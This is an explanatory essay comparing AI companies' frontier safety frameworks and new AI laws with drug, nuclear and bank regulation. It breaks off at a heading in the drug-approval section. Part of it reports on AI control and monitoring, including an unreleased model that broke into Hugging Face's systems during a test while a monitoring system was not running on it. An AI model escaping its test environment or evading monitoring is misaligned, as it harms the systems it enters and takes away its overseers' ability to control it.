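# Who should define what counts as safe AI: drug, nuclear and bank regulation compared with standards written by AI companies

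## What a safety standard is and who can claim to set one

A safety standard is a written rule for what a product or firm must show or do to count as safe enough. Public authorities and expert committees spent decades developing such rules for medicines, nuclear reactors and banks. AI companies wrote the first rules for their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Whether companies should keep setting these rules is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on what a standard contains.

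A regulator is a public body with legal power to write binding rules, inspect firms and punish them. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence. A standards body is an organisation, usually private, whose committees write technical standards. Two of the best known, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. They cannot fine anyone, and their standards gain legal force only when a law or contract refers to them.

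ISO and IEC also publish advice for people who draft standards. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), which they reconfirmed in July 2025, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". Engineers can measure how often a helmet cracks, but how many cracked helmets a society will accept is a different kind of fact, if it is one at all. The definition leaves open who decides what level of risk is tolerable.

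### Four decisions inside every standard

Whoever writes a safety standard has to decide how much risk is tolerable, what test counts as evidence, who runs the test, and what happens after a failure. These four decisions usually appear together in one document, so it is easy to miss that different people could make them.

Suppose a company has trained a model that answers advanced biology questions. The ability that helps a student or a vaccine researcher might also help someone make a biological weapon.

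Somebody has to decide how large an added chance of an attack is acceptable in return for the benefits. This includes deciding whether to measure the added chance against a world without AI or against one in which textbooks and rival models already offer some of the same help. A legislature could decide this itself or instruct a regulator to.

The next step is to choose an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers could give the model a biology exam, count how often it refuses dangerous requests, or compare how well beginners do a harmless stand-in task with and without its help. These tests measure different things. A high exam score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use it. A committee of biologists and AI researchers would be well placed to choose among the tests.

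The company could then run the test itself, pay an outside firm to run it, or hand the model to a government laboratory. The company has the best access to the model and the most to lose from a bad result.

Last, failing the standard must have a consequence, or the standard is only advice. The company might delay the release or restrict the model to vetted users, or a regulator might forbid the sale.

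A legislature, a scientific committee, a government laboratory and a regulator could each make one of the four decisions. A single company could also make all four, as a developer does when it writes a frontier safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The same problem arises with older kinds of standards, where ISO and IEC tell drafters that a critical issue is whether the committee assesses a product's risk or leaves that to the manufacturer.

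### Expertise and public mandate

People who claim the right to set a standard appeal to one of two grounds. Expertise is the claim to know how the thing works and how to measure it. It bears mainly on the test. A public mandate is authority that comes from voters, or from a law that their representatives passed. It bears mainly on tolerable risk and on consequences, because those decisions expose people to danger without asking each of them, and use force of law against firms. A virologist can judge better than a senator whether an evaluation measures anything relevant to weapons. The virologist has no better claim than anyone else to decide how much danger a city should live with. (The choice of tester needs competence too, but independence matters at least as much.)

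Value judgments get into tests as well. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for comparing AI models. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Counting a slur and a weapon recipe as one failure each treats them as equally harmful, even if the benchmark's designers didn't intend that.

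Pass rates can also be a misleading guide to how often harm will occur. Yu and colleagues took an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which had refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, and weighted its failures by how often such requests appear in real conversations. The estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a sevenfold difference despite similar refusal rates. Someone has to choose which of these figures the standard will use, and that choice is only partly technical.

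American agencies once hoped to separate the two grounds by rule. A 1983 National Research Council report urged them to distinguish risk assessment, the scientific estimate of a danger, from risk management, the decision about what to do. The Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) recounts that the report also recommended that agencies publish their assessments before deciding anything and have outside scientists review them. The scheme is sensible, and it works as long as scientists can produce the estimate.

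### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

Weinberg's first example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by half a per cent. Standard-setters at the time accepted about that much radiation per year for the public. Testing for that increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%, and both numbers are impractical.

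The other example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated its probability by drawing a tree of component failures and combining the known failure rates, and got answers around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because checking one directly would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and because no one could prove that the tree included every way a reactor can fail.

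Weinberg thought a question could be trans-scientific for any of three reasons: the experiment would cost too much, the subject is too variable, as when a government must predict what one particular person will do, or the question is about what is valuable. All three kinds of difficulty arise in the biological weapon example. Attacks are too rare for their frequency to be measured reliably, and nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment. The outcome also depends on whether some individual decides to try. Weighing the benefit of better biology tutoring against a small chance of mass death is a value judgment that experiments can't settle. The worry about missing branches applies to benchmarks too: of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and just two looked for failures nobody had foreseen.

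*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to *Minerva* with the same title as the essay Weinberg had published there, fairly objects that Weinberg mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters in practice for AI, because better evaluations may turn some of today's guesses into measurements within a few years but will not settle how much risk is worth taking.

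Weinberg matched each kind of question to a procedure, using the American debate over the supersonic airliner as his example. Whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer was a scientific question, which scientists could settle in their usual way. The effect of the engines' exhaust on the ozone layer was more doubtful, so Weinberg favoured a formal hearing with opposing experts under cross-examination, as in the licensing of American reactors. Whether to build the aircraft at all was a political question. Throughout, scientists had one special duty, to state where science ends. Weinberg thought that people with a position to protect find this hard, and cited the radiation dispute, in which neither side would admit that the question had no scientific answer.

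### Who draws the line

Weinberg conceded that the border between science and trans-science is elusive, but still treated locating it as a job for honest experts. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted this. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990) she studied the scientists who advise American regulators, and the title refers to their rise as a further branch of government. Looking back on the book in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff says its main finding was that no boundary between science and policy exists beforehand, and that advisers and agencies create it as they give and take advice.

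*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) contrasts research science with "regulatory science". In research science, university researchers work without fixed deadlines, publish their results and answer to their peers. Governments and companies produce regulatory science, often without publishing it, and they work to legal deadlines and have to satisfy courts and legislators. The methods of regulatory science are less settled, and far more money depends on the result. Most evaluations of frontier models are closer to regulatory science.

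The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handled this negotiation badly in one review and better in the next. In the late 1970s it was revising its limit on ozone in the air, and its official advisers criticised the science. The EPA turned to a friendlier committee and argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter outside the advisers' remit. It was sued and drew a good deal of scorn. In the next review, the agency let its advisers discuss that definition and the method of assessing risk, and consulted them at least twice. They eventually backed a method that their predecessors had attacked. Jasanoff credits the change of procedure, but grants that the EPA had also improved its analysis by then.

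The other dispute concerned Alar, a chemical farmers used to regulate plant growth. EPA staff concluded from animal studies that it posed a significant cancer risk and should be taken off the market promptly. The agency's scientific panel judged all the studies flawed, so the EPA asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new ones, which apparently confirmed the danger. By setting the standard of evidence, the panel had in practice decided that sales would continue for the time being, a decision it had no mandate to make.

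Environmental groups suspected that industry had captured the panel. Regulatory capture means that a regulator or standards body comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because experts may come from the industry, hope to return to it, or hear its side most often. Jasanoff adds that experts can also disagree honestly, because fields such as toxicology and epidemiology teach different ideas of what a good experiment is. In AI, likewise, a panel of machine-learning engineers could lean towards the tests that engineers like without anyone having captured it.

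Jasanoff and Weinberg disagree about procedure. Jasanoff holds that courtroom-style hearings entrench disagreement, and prefers repeated discussion among experts, officials and interested groups, with the scientists' role still formally separate from the policymaker's. The best evidence for this is a review of sulfites, preservatives that had caused fatal allergic reactions. An expert panel first proposed warning labels, then changed its mind after a public meeting and recommended banning some uses, such as on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and no serious opposition followed. But this is one of only a handful of cases, which Jasanoff chose herself, and a lack of opposition is better evidence that people accepted a decision than that it made them safer. In each case, an agency also had the legal power to decide once discussion ended, which may not be true of negotiations over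 AI standards.

### Should experts decide?

The argument for leaving standards to experts is strongest where a question has a technical answer. If every safety rod in a certain type of reactor fails just as the turbine trips, catastrophe follows unless there are further countermeasures, and Weinberg thought the public had nothing to add to that. Public debate also makes remote accidents seem likely through repetition, and Weinberg thought American reactors had piled up safety systems as a result. Knowledge of frontier models is even more concentrated, since the developer's staff have seen the training and the internal test results. Some people also fear that wider participation will blur what safety means. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, said in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that protecting civilisation from destruction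 is obviously a different matter from who appears in AI-generated pictures.

However, knowing how to build an AI system does not make a company expert in everything the system does. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made this case in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023). Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they argued against a narrowly technical approach and for one that treats an AI system as part of the social systems around it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* summarises their other arguments, that the technical agenda cannot settle what accountability AI companies owe or how to govern the technology, and that the values of more kinds of people should be considered. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual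 Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* adds that people outside the companies developing AI often have the expertise needed to reduce harm. In the weapons example, hospitals, police and the suppliers of laboratory materials would have some of that expertise.

This argument seems right about tolerable risk but less decisive about tests. Solana's complaint is about which harms count as safety issues. Even if one accepts it, it gives developers no special claim to decide how much of the gravest risk others should bear. But the critics are better at naming who is missing than at designing a procedure. A workshop that Lazar co-organised found community groups absent from much work on AI safety, and the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reports that their precise role remained an open question. Despite the complaints about noise, Weinberg favoured letting the public take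 part. He gave open debate some of the credit for American reactors having containment shells at a time when Soviet pressurised-water reactors did not, though an influential expert committee may have mattered as much.

### Why drugs, nuclear power and banks

People who want a model for AI rules usually look to the same few industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examines medicines, finance, nuclear energy, food and transport in its briefing *Mission critical* (2023), and accepts that none is a perfect match for AI.

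Drugs, nuclear power and banking have two features in common. First, the firm knows more than the public. A drug company holds the trial data, a plant operator knows the state of the valves, and a bank knows which of its loans are going bad. Second, failure harms outsiders. Fallout can reach people who never bought the plant's electricity, a drug can injure an unborn child, and a collapsing bank can cost taxpayers who never banked there. So customers cannot protect themselves by shopping carefully, and a firm that cuts corners does not bear all the harm it causes. Frontier AI models have both features. The developer sees test results that nobody else sees, and a biological attack carried out with a model's help could harm people who never used it.

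AI differs most from drugs and reactors in what there is to test. A drug has a stated use and dose, and a reactor stands on one site, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that many AI risks depend on the system and setting in which people use a model. Testing the model alone before release will miss some of these risks.

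## How AI companies wrote the first standards for their own models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. No government had yet set a limit on how dangerous a general-purpose model could become. The first version set out a series of "AI Safety Levels", each pairing a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards it required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

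OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's staff would grade each model's danger from low to critical in four areas. The company promised to release only models graded medium or lower with their safeguards on, and to stop developing any that were still graded critical.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The British and South Korean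 governments announced the commitments, but each company set its own thresholds.

The companies borrowed from one another. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its internal reports and credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track.

### Inside one framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. The policy sets four capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems with enough trust and access to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold.

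Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress runs at twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend points to further acceleration. At twice the pace, one year brings two years of progress, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

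Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, its own experts weigh the evidence and write it up in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic counts acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

That last provision mattered when Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But an outsider trying to enforce the rule would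 have to work out which one counts.

Anthropic lists its safeguards in two columns. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. For the research threshold, this includes ambitious security projects, logging all critical AI development work and having AI search the logs for threats, and systematic tests of how its models behave. The second column recommends that every developer be required to show that neither a state-backed team nor any employee, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe with the model or a stolen copy of it. Developers should also have to argue convincingly that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit alone to meeting the recommendations in the second column.

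Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bounty programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and marked the goal complete in October, ahead of schedule. The comparison may well be sound, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

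Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help choose its directors. The decision needs approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

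An outside reviewer must also examine a Risk Report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge. The trust approves the choice of reviewer. The reviewer may publish criticism but has no power to stop a release. (Whether such reviewers can be independent of the companies they assess is a separate problem.)

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who apply the policy, also propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and no public authority has to agree. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect.

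### One threshold, three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people without rare expertise make a biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers models that help people with low to medium resources in ways that add to expected harm on a severe scale.

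OpenAI's fixed date keeps its threshold from moving when rival models improve. Anthropic gives no date for this threshold, but for its next one, on novel weapons, it suggests a comparison with the best models of 2023. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to an estimate of risk, because expected harm depends on how many people try to cause it as well as how much help they get. That also makes it the hardest to measure, for the reasons Weinberg gave.

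None of the three companies says how likely an attack would have to be before the risk became intolerable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but this definition covers only the size of the harm.

OpenAI is more specific about testing. Its evaluations cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Each automated test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as trials in a real laboratory. The group recommends what to do, OpenAI's management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

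The companies also attach different consequences to similar abilities. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. When a model can do the work of the few specialists able to design new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends much stronger security for the whole industry at that point but doesn't promise it. A model could plausibly cross both thresholds, though they are not identical, and then only OpenAI would be required to halt development.

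### What the revisions changed

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025. It introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 and two months later gave the trust the power to demand an outside review.

Other changes loosened Anthropic's policy. In October 2024 the company doubled the interval between full evaluations to six months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model is well short of each threshold, since the best tests kept changing. Anthropic also admitted to four lapses in the policy's first year, and the new text relaxed at least two of the requirements the company had missed. Among the lapses,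 one round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. Eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The explanation is reasonable, but a critic of companies writing their own rules would have predicted the timing.

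The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, and the company does now disclose more. It defended dropping the promise by arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that this had not happened yet.

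Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold that Anthropic's own models have reached or are about to reach. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic must then match them before it continues. It may also choose to pause at other times.

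The research threshold was hard to define. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the threshold took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. The rewrite replaced that version two weeks later, and Anthropic reworded the new one in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement.

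OpenAI's revision of April 2025 also tightened the rules in some areas and loosened them in others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI began to require safeguards against models that cause harm on their own initiative, including inside the company. But it stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework, arguing that this needs solutions across society. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

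OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do this only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version has a more sensible structure, but objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

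### The first model at the Critical level

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI was pausing work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the strictest part of its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had left that standard unwritten and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

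By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

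Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI put its largest training run on hold and stopped one kind of training for about two weeks. OpenAI also made a new monitoring system mandatory for training its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. The system had not been running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. Any framework built on capability thresholds has this weakness, because the stronger safeguards start only once somebody recognises that a model has reached the threshold.

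On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the model's Critical rating, the company's first, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the model had been released by 4 September, about a month after the pause.

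Both sides of the argument can cite this episode. OpenAI slowed down a valuable product because of its own evaluation, without an order from a regulator. But it also decided what safeguards a Critical model needs while a finished one was waiting for release, and then judged for itself that Astra had them.

### How law came to rest on these documents

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification.

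Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the main duties.

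In SB 53, the legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The casualty threshold is far below OpenAI's "thousands of people". But lawmakers set no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and left the thresholds and tests to the developers. A company can be fined for breaking its published framework, but may be in full compliance if it publishes a weak one and follows it.

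Companies can also choose which of their documents the state enforces. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the text it designates under SB 53 and also the public summary required by the European Union's code of practice. Its *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for its safety work, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with legal requirements in separate documents and calls its policy voluntary. As a result, the best-known promises are not necessarily the ones a prosecutor can enforce. Companies have a fair reason to keep the documents separate, since a company that risks a fine for missing an ambitious goal will be tempted to set easier ones.

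The most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. According to the report, lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

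The report finds that California's system for checking AI companies is unfinished. The state still has to strengthen the network of people able to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also has to decide how detailed a framework must be, since a vague one would give it little to verify. Singer and colleagues still call the law a critical first step. Experts in this field move easily between organizations. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

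New York followed with the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

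They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
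3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He expected the companies to police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and investors in San Francisco as delighted with the hands-off approach.

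A federal task force now oversees the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has until about mid-February to settle how the government should handle AI. It is building a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

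The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a schedule. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

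Oddly, each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor could check it against. The company will also write those standards itself. The schedule may still be useful, because outsiders can notice a missed date more easily than a weak control.

### What the companies still decide

Neither the state laws nor the accord takes any of the four decisions fully out of the companies' hands.

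| Decision | In a company's framework | What California adds | What the accord adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is tolerable | The developer decides | A legal definition of catastrophic risk, but no limit on its probability | Nothing |
| What test counts as evidence | The developer chooses | A duty to publish the approach | Meetings to agree on best practices |
| Who runs the test | The developer, sometimes with outsiders it selects | A duty to disclose the use of outside assessors | An external auditor that the company hires |
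| What follows from failing | The developer decides | Fines for breaking the published framework | Board oversight of repairs, with no penalty |

There is a good case for having let developers write the first standards. They had the models and the people who understood them, and could revise a rule in weeks. Nobody else had written anything comparable in 2023. If the companies had waited for governments to act, those governments would have had less to build on. California's law came two years after Anthropic's first policy, and GovAI counts the company frameworks among the foundations of that law, the RAISE Act and the European rules.

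These advantages mostly concern the choice of test. They don't give Anthropic's chief executive and one colleague any special standing to decide how much risk is tolerable. The company also applies the test itself and can amend it as its models approach the threshold. Anthropic reworded its research threshold twice in the months before declaring it met. The second rewording made the threshold harder to meet, yet Anthropic still announced in a securities filing that it had met it, which a company determined to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do. Good faith explains this better than the rules do, and another company may not act with as much good faith.

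The developers themselves now argue that company standards are not enough. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably be best carried out by third parties that govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 is stronger evidence than these requests, because the company gave up a demanding promise on the ground that its rivals might not make the same one. Asking for regulation takes little effort, and large companies may hope for rules that suit them. If Anthropic's reasoning is right, a company can write a good test on its own, but only someone with authority over all the companies can ensure that failing it has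 consequences.

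## Drug approval: making the seller prove safety before sale

American drug law is the usual model for stopping a dangerous product before it reaches the public. Between 1906 and 1973, Congress, scientists, officials and judges built the FDA's power to reject new medicines, and the two biggest steps followed disasters.

### From false labels to permission

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials seize medicines that were adulterated or falsely labelled. It did not require testing, and officials could act only once a medicine was on the market. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act covered false statements about ingredients but not false promises of a cure. Congress banned fraudulent promises the next year, but officials then had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

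In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine broke no federal law. The FDA could seize the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, only because its label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none.

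Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. A company now had to file evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but did not have to show that the drug worked. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug.

Under this arrangement, much could depend on one official. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data was thin and worried about reports of nerve damage. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. The company withdrew the application after news of the birth defects arrived from abroad. By then it had already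 sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors as "investigational" supplies, a practice on which the law put few limits.

The 1962 amendments closed both gaps by requiring companies to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug and to follow rules when experimenting on people. Companies also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. Thalidomide doesn't fully explain this last requirement, because it was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated advertising for years, and the thalidomide scandal won enough votes to pass a bill already before Congress.

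### How "substantial evidence" got its meaning

Congress defined "substantial evidence" only in outline. According to the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019), the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and had to allow those experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label promises. The law did not explain what made an investigation adequate.

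The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. There were about 4,000 of these, too many for the agency's staff to review, so in 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to do it. About 180 outside experts, in 30 panels, graded each claim on each label. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or 31%, not effective.

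Companies fought to keep profitable drugs on sale, often by submitting testimonials from doctors who liked them. The FDA needed a rule for rejecting such evidence, and published one in May 1970. Under the rule, an adequate and well-controlled study had to have a clear objective, choose patients soundly, limit bias, compare the drug with something else, and analyse the results properly. The rule was less rigid than its reputation suggests. From the start, it accepted comparisons with a placebo, an established treatment or the records of earlier patients, because different diseases call for different designs.

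The Supreme Court upheld the rule in June 1973, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* and three related cases. It held that the FDA could withdraw a drug without a hearing if the company had no study that met the rule. The Court wrote that the beliefs of physicians, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". Hynson still won a hearing because its studies arguably met the rule. In one of the related cases, the Court held that the FDA, rather than a trial judge, should decide first whether a product counts as a new drug.

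It had taken eleven years to turn the phrase into a test that the FDA could enforce.

### An approval today

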